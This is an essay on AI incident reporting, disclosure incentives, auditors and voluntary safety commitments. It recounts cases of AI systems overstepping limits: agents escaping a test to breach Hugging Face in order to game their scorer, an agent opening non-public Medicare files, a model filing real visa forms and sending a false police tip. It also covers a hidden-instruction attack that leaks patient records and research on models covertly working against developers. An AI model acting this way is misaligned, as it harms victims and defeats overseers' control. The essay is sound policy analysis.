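Disclosing one incident can help developers find others. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). An official at CISA, the American cyber security agency, says in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026)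 that what one organization detects protects others.

### Why firms keep quiet

Suppose a private hospital discovers that an instruction hidden in a referral letter made its AI agent send patient records to a stranger. The hospital blocks the attack the same day, but 200 other hospitals use the same agent. Each has a 5% chance of suffering the same attack before the supplier finds the fault, and each attack would cost £400,000. An early warning that prevented all of these attacks would save an expected £4 million (200 × 0.05 × £400,000).

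A public warning might cost the hospital that found the trick £100,000: £50,000 in legal claims and fines, £30,000 in lost business, £10,000 in damage from people who read about the trick and try a variation, and £10,000 in staff time. The hospital might get advice worth £15,000 from others in response. It would still lose £85,000 overall, so it doesn't publish the warning.

The legal risk comes from the same details that make a report useful. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Reporting also carries a reputational risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer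 information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

Competition law can discourage firms from talking to each other, because rivals who discuss what to release or delay may look like a cartel. CIPAC, a former US government council for infrastructure companies, gave participants legal protection so executives could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Its replacement leaves out that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Firms also have a good security reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of an attack can teach others to repeat it.

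Employees sometimes report what their employers won't, but they often put their careers at risk by doing so. In the whistleblowing cases that Beri and Baker (2026) studied, only 13% of whistleblowers reported anonymously, and between 57% and 67% of cases led to retaliation. Few people would take that risk to report an incident that harmed nobody.

### Confidentiality, protection and compulsion

A confidential channel would spare the hospital the lost business and the copycat attacks. Legal protection would remove the claims and fines. A duty to report would leave all these costs in place but add a fine for not reporting. The table uses an assumed fine of £500,000 and an assumed 10% chance that the regulator finds out, so not reporting costs the hospital £50,000 on average.

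| Arrangement | If the hospital reports | If it stays silent | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public report, no protection | Loses £85,000 | No cost | Stays silent |
| Confidential channel | Loses £45,000 | No cost | Stays silent |
| Public report with legal protection | Loses £35,000 | No cost | Stays silent |
| Confidential channel with legal protection | Gains £5,000 | No cost | Reports |
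| Compulsory public report | Loses £85,000 | Loses £50,000 | Stays silent |
| Compulsory confidential report | Loses £45,000 | Loses £50,000 | Reports |

A single measure might be enough with different numbers. But the less a report costs the firm, the smaller the penalty needed for it to comply.

Confidentiality can keep a warning from other people who need it. The £4 million saving depends on someone passing the warning to the other hospitals, with the first hospital's name removed if necessary. The patients whose records leaked also need to know, and a confidential report to a regulator may never reach them.

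Legal protection that is too broad can shelter careless firms. A narrower law could stop a court from using a hospital's report as evidence but still let patients sue on other evidence. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is fairly narrow, because it protects companies for sharing signs of an attack but not for having weak security. Congress had extended it only to 11 December 2026, though a bill that passed the House would keep it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The act covers cyber threats, so it may offer little protection to a developer whose agent caused harm without hacking anything.

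Mandatory reporting can discourage firms from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company can avoid reporting by assessing less. If the duty is very broad, however, officials may receive more trivial reports than they can read.

The Trump administration has recently pressed companies to report AI incidents and sought to reduce the legal risk of doing so. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force is not a regulator, and no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta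 velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site.

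### Who tells whom

Organisations already share warnings through several systems. The oldest are the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies in the same industry warn each other about attacks.

| System | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Who can read the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sector ISACs | Member companies | The centre and its members | No general deadline | Members, often without the sender's name |
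| Frontier Model Forum | Member AI developers | Each other | No published deadline | Members that signed the agreement |
| US and UK testing institutes | Developers with voluntary agreements | The institute | Depends on the agreement | The institute, and the public if it publishes |
| Public incident databases | Volunteers, researchers and journalists | The database | Usually after the news breaks | Everyone |
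| EU rules | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Regulators |
| California law | Frontier developers | The state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A state office | 72 hours | Mainly officials |

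Companies often share warnings faster when they trust the recipients. An ISAC member can warn the others within an hour if it believes they will keep the details private, while a firm legally required to report within 15 days may take all 15. Membership also affects who shapes an ISAC. Eight large American telecoms companies formed one in 2026 to cover blind spots in their individual defences, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). Its first board consists of the founders' security chiefs, so a small rural phone company has no say in how it starts.

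The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers. Members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they have used the agreement. Organisations that use their models, such as hospitals, can't see the information they exchange.

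A testing institute can understand a technical report better than most government offices can. But CAISSI, the American institute formerly called CAISI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) also says officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A developer that doesn't know who else will read its report might be slower to confide in an institute.

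The best-known public incident databases are those of the Responsible AI Collaborative and the OECD. The Federation of American Scientists considers them better suited to public accountability than to government use, because their scope and reliability are limited. A database built largely on news stories will seldom include a failure that an engineer caught in time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) would count such a failure, because its definition covers events that "did or could have caused harm". *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to selected bodies in government, industry and civil society, rather than keeping it secret or publishing it.

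The state laws differ more in reporting speed than in scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's and New York's laws impose duties only on model developers. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that California's law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. The retailer with the refund agent has no duty under either law. When somebody runs an agent on a downloaded model, no frontier developer has useful records. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

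A federal rule under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA would cover many adopters. It would require infrastructure companies to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule will exempt most small businesses. The exemption makes sense for a company with two office staff, but attackers often try a method on small targets first, so CISA may miss early warnings.

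### The proposed AI centre

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 a CISA official described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have announced the centre's opening since then.

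IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing ISACs could share warnings about AI threats. Their members already trust each other, and a hospital is unlikely to have the staff to follow two centres. IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, since it would keep its role if the government agreed. The drawback is that a flaw in one model can affect hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day, and a warning might have to pass through a dozen centres. A small AI team that wrote each warning once and sent it to every existing ISAC would probably be cheaper than a new membership body.

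American companies have two other ways to share warnings. Since January 2025, CISA (2025) has offered a voluntary process for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, utilities and banks use it to avoid searching for or repairing the same flaws twice, and that the White House declined to say which companies take part. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider, before they join, how the scheme will handle liability and confidentiality.

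Gold Eagle checks each flaw, removes duplicates and tells the vendor, which is part of what an AI centre might do. It isn't meant for reports of an agent that ignored its instructions. Gold Eagle might help if the hospital discovered a programming error in its agent's software, but the hospital would need to tell someone else if the agent emailed the wrong person.

### Asking the public

Jackson also suggests a system, "SeeSay4AI", through which the public could report AI misbehaviour or misuse. It would resemble the "See Something, Say Something" campaign, in which the American government asked people to report signs of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. He acknowledges that the tips from that campaign varied in accuracy and value, but he thinks a central system would be more useful than scattered anecdotes on social media, and that AI could help sort the reports.

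He also suggests a version for data centres, where many companies share the same machines. If one company's agent started using far more computing than expected, the others might notice their own systems slowing down and could report it before the operator had worked out which system was at fault.

The public version is a brief sketch, with no proposed operator or rule for handling reports. The main task would be sorting them. Suppose 100,000 reports arrive each month and one in 1,000 describes a serious new fault. A sorting tool that catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 2% of the others would pass on 90 serious reports and 1,998 false alarms. Three or four people could read these at 15 minutes each, which would take about 520 hours a month, but only about one in 23 of the reports they read would describe a serious new fault.

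The tool could also look for clusters of similar complaints, as a consumer group does. But the public can't see, and so can't report, most of what happens inside a developer's test environment.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to the essay *The Courtesy Regime*. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's notice.

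Both companies came forward quickly, though no law clearly required them to. Arnold and Llerena explain why the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably wouldn't have required a report. All three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

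OpenAI's agents met some of these conditions better than others. They got around their restrictions, but they may have been using every available method rather than deceiving anyone. The test measured their hacking ability, and OpenAI hadn't designed it to make them attack a real company. The higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. California officials later said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

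Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets such a criterion until someone investigates it, and that reporting is supposed to start the investigation. Their own account of the break-in supports this objection. In July they wrote that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test, but in August the investigators concluded that the agents had done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A law could therefore require a short notice at once and a fuller report later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where a full report would delay the response.

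On 16 October, three American agencies published a simpler definition in voluntary guidance. It covers any incident in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. It also covers near misses, and the agencies invite companies to report both. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, so the hospital in the earlier example would have to treat its leak as an ordinary cyber incident. The definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach without an argument about deception or catastrophe.

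It would also cover less dramatic failures. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that couldn't load a practice copy of a visa form, so it submitted the real form on a US government website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. None went any further, but the same fault in an agent that handles payments could be expensive.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have changed little for Hugging Face, since OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of finding the likely source. Requiring developers to give details might have helped more. California's law requires little more than the date and a short summary, but other developers needed to know how the agents had escaped, what instructions they had received and how OpenAI noticed. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, but according to GovAI, the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what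 they learn with the rest of the industry.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, just over three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

Most of that delay came before OpenAI knew. Depending on when in August it found out, detection took 44 to 74 days, and telling Australia took another 10 to 40. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the time after discovery, by 7 to 37 days.

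An Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows the same pattern. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. If developers searched their agents' records every week, they could shorten such delays much more than a tighter legal deadline would. GovAI's proposals would help by specifying which data developers must keep and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. If the agent that contacted Medicare's systems had identified itself, the Australians might have traced it to OpenAI in June.

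Who receives the report also matters. A report to California's emergency office wouldn't necessarily have reached the Australian government, and opening files doesn't fit the state's harm categories. Australian privacy law can require an agency to notify people of a serious data breach, but the agency has to know about the breach first. A duty to tell the affected organisation directly would have helped Australia most.

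| Form of reporting | Hugging Face | Medicare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sector ISAC | Could have sent the intruder's traces to other companies before the public notice | Little, unless Australian staff noticed the agent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other developers could have had technical details from 20 July | Other developers could have looked for similar cases from August |
| Testing institute | An expert reader for OpenAI's evidence in July | A possible route to the Australian government in August |
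| Gold Eagle | Could have passed on the unknown software flaw that the agents used to escape | Useful only if the agent had used a software flaw |
| Public database or tip line | A record of the breach after the news | A record after the news |
| 72-hour report to a regulator | No earlier warning | An earlier warning, if the regulator passed it on |
| Direct notice to the victim within 72 hours | Little change | Australia would have known 7 to 37 days sooner |
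| Near-miss reports | Earlier escapes, if there were any, might have led OpenAI to strengthen its test environment | The same, if the earlier cases were similar |

The table is based on the assumption that companies would have used each system promptly. The Forum's agreement already existed in July, and OpenAI may have used it to share details that outsiders never saw.

### What carries over from aviation

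In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for breaking a rule by accident, though not for a crime. AI companies could similarly let staff report mistakes and near misses to a neutral body, with limited protection from penalties for those who report.

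Aviation's anonymity would be much harder to copy, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report that an unreleased model had escaped from a test and attacked a website that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even if it didn't name the company. Combining many reports into a summary, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would hide the companies better but leave out the technical details that help engineers most.

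Pilots also usually notice when they have nearly hit something, whereas OpenAI took weeks to learn about the Medicare files. Pilots broadly agree on what a near miss looks like, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. AI reports are also more sensitive, because an account of how an agent broke out of a test could be very useful to a criminal, unlike an account of a confusing approach chart.

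Aviation supplements confidential reports with compulsory measures. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline wants it to, and regulators can ground aircraft. GovAI likewise recommends investigating serious AI incidents independently and testing legal protection for companies that report early. On 18 November, experts advising California's governor recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

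The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed in Congress, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would determine the causes of major cyber incidents but couldn't enforce rules, and that nobody would face liability because of its findings. These limits might make witnesses more candid. The board could probably have investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police might not have qualified, because the model sent it without hacking anything.

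## Voluntary commitments, private auditors and law

METR saw OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to share them. An investigator with legal powers might not have needed OpenAI's agreement. Companies, outside bodies and governments can share the work of making and enforcing rules in several ways that fall between a company's own promise and a law. These differ in who writes the rule, who checks that companies follow it and what happens when a company breaks it.

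| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company pledge | The company | The company, or an evaluator it chooses | Bad publicity, unless the company changes the pledge first | Anthropic's promise to pause |
| Industry agreement | Rival companies together | Usually the members | Criticism or expulsion | DNA manufacturers' screening rules |
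| Pledge to government | Companies and officials | Mostly the companies and auditors they hire | Official displeasure | White House Accord |
| Licensed private auditor | The government sets the goal and the auditor sets the details | The auditor, under government supervision | The company loses its approval; a lax auditor loses its licence | Regulatory markets |
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator, or an auditor whom the law requires | Fines or court orders | Illinois's SB 315 |

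Voluntary commitments and law are not always separate in practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so a company that breaks a voluntary pledge may face legal action. A statute can also be weaker than it looks if it only requires a company to follow a plan it wrote itself.

### When a firm keeps a costly promise

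Suppose two rival developers have each promised to finish three months of safety tests before releasing a new model. The invented figures below are one developer's profit from its model, in millions of pounds.

| What the developer does | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its promise | 60 | 10 |
| Breaks it and expects no penalty | 80 | 40 |
| Breaks it and expects to lose 25 | 55 | 15 |
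| Breaks it and expects to lose 35 | 45 | 5 |

Without a penalty, a developer earns more by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does. Both developers break it and earn £40 million each, although they would have earned £60 million each if both had kept it. If the expected penalty is £25 million, each earns most by doing what the other does. If it is £35 million, each keeps its promise even if the other doesn't.

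The expected penalty depends on the chance that a breach is discovered. If a known breach would cost £100 million in fines and lost customers, a 25% chance of discovery gives an expected penalty of £25 million (the third row), and a 35% chance gives £35 million (the fourth). An auditor who makes discovery slightly more likely could therefore make the promise much more reliable, even if the fine stays the same.

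### The record of company pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. Their promises included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public record. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

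A low score may reflect secrecy, as in the AI Safety Index, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. But the commitments gave the public no way to tell a careful company from a careless one, so careless companies risked little by breaking them.

Companies have done better at keeping promises that anyone can check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and a few others signed later. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. This promise was also easier to keep because publishing a document costs a company much less than delaying a product.

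Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors raced ahead.

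Anthropic went from promising the fourth row of the payoff table to promising something like the third. Changing the policy openly was better than breaking it quietly, but it also showed that a company can withdraw a pledge when it becomes burdensome. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. A company can evidently be cautious without having promised to be, but outsiders can't rely on it.

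Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and outsiders review some of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it did not publish this view until November, nearly four months after the mid-July date.

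### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

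Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR about a month later, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

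Anthropic plans to give evaluators three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

A METR study published three weeks later shows how much redaction can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the September commitment, because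 the work had started earlier.

McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a serious reason, and also a convenient one for a company with trade secrets. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where they must rely on METR's word.

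*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor overstates its power, since a supervisor can order changes and a bank can't ask it to leave. An evaluator without legal power can still make a breach more likely to become public, but METR will have an effect only if customers, investors or officials react to its findings.

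OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators followed on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its study of whether models covertly work against OpenAI into four questions, including whether training rewards them for doing so.

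These questions are useful, but they limit the work in advance. An evaluator with employee-like access could follow an unexpected clue into another part of the company, while one with scoped access would have to ask first. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the pilot to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating to the weaker of its two commitments, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one.

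### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

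The companies agreed to four layers of control, and at a meeting on 3 December they set dates for them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the dates.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities, and stop them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
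| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Test whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

By early December, the companies had agreed on when to start but not on what counts as passing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. If one company hired six experts for a year and another hired an accounting firm to read its policies for a week, both could truthfully report that they had hired an external auditor by the deadline.

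The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have named an auditor. Customers can't check whether an audit was any good unless the companies release the results, which the published December milestones don't mention.

Pledges to a government also tend to weaken during negotiation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. An earlier draft called for access 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the signed order calls for about a month. By comparison, Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI on a single group of questions.

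A government can take a company to court over its conduct whether or not the company has kept its pledges. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge could order OpenAI to change its practices or pay for breaking the law, which no signatory of the Accord can do. But the state first has to prove its case, and a lawsuit comes after the harm has occurred.

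### An older test in DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have regulated themselves for much longer. In 2009 several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to check each order for genetic sequences from dangerous organisms and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The consortium estimates that its members control about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make DNA.

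Some other manufacturers also screen orders, but few countries require them to. Researchers who want a harmless gene quickly have no reason to care whether the supplier screens. A criminal would want a supplier that doesn't, so the share of the industry that has joined is an unreliable guide to how much protection the public gets.

A supplier can also have a screening policy that fails in practice. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders that they believed a sound screening system would have stopped. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled them. One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, helped found SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers free screening software, so he was also arguing for a remedy he had worked on. Still, an outside test like this reveals far more than asking suppliers whether they screen.

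Even when screening software is free, DNA suppliers have to pay people to investigate suspicious orders. Suppose a supplier fills 20,000 orders a year at £80 each. Its software flags 200 of them (1%), and an employee paid £50 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order. Screening costs £20,000 a year, or £1 an order, which is 1.25% of the price. If better machines cut the price to £8 and nothing else changes, screening costs 12.5% of the price. Suppliers that skip it then have a real advantage, so a voluntary rule that worked when DNA was expensive may stop working as DNA gets cheaper.

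At first, governments mostly issued voluntary guidance, as the United States did in 2010 and Britain in 2024. An American framework of April 2024 then told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, so a supplier that refused would lose much of its market. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

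Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list global screening of DNA orders among the research priorities of the *Singapore Consensus*, which more than 100 people from 13 countries helped to write. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

The consortium of DNA companies has lasted because screening costs its members little and one disaster could ruin all of them. Frontier AI developers share the risk of ruin, but cooperation would cost them much more. Holding back a model for three months might cost a developer billions, so the consortium's survival is weak evidence that AI companies would keep following an expensive rule.

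### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a middle way between detailed government rules and self-regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them quickly enough, while self-regulation leaves companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

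Under one proposal, the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's goal. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

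For example, the government might require AI agents that order drugs for hospitals to make fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 orders. One private regulator could test each agent heavily before launch, while another could check live orders and be able to stop the agent within seconds. If the second method achieves the same safety at half the cost, agent suppliers will switch to it, without any official needing to know about it in advance.

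This works for dangerous drug orders because they are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1% chance a year of a major disaster, and a lax private regulator has a single client whose real risk is 3%. The chance of no disaster in five years is 86% for that client (0.97^5) and 95% for a developer at the 1% limit, so the government would probably see no disaster from either. It would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it hoped they would supply.

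California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was the closest American version of the idea. Under that version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification was optional, but it would give developers a defence in court if someone sued them over an injury or damaged property.

Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, developers must satisfy a private regulator to operate, whereas SB 813 originally offered certified developers lower liability. If the certifier is honest and has good tests, this offer could persuade developers to take more care than the courts would demand. A lax certifier, however, would reduce injured people's chance of compensation and developers' incentive to be careful.

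California also passed AB 1405, which, as drafted in 2025, set up a public register that auditors of AI systems would have to join and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't oblige AI companies to hire an honest one. The two Californian laws thus began with separate parts of a regulatory market, with SB 813 giving companies a reason to seek approval and AB 1405 regulating some of the people who might grant it.

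Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's lawmakers considered compulsory audits for frontier developers in 2025 but removed them from SB 53 before passing it. Under the Illinois law, a developer can't skip an audit on the grounds that its rivals go without one. But the law doesn't by itself create a supply of good auditors, and the delay until 2028 helps only if auditors use it to develop methods. Auditors also need a standard to measure against, and if that standard is the developer's own safety plan, a vague plan will be easier to satisfy than a demanding one.

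### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In nearly all these schemes, the company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. More than a century of experience in finance shows that this worry is well founded.

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match, and the rise was concentrated among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest.

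Credit rating agencies are paid by the issuers whose securities they rate, and the consequences can be severe. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers explains only part of this failure, because the agencies' models were also poor.

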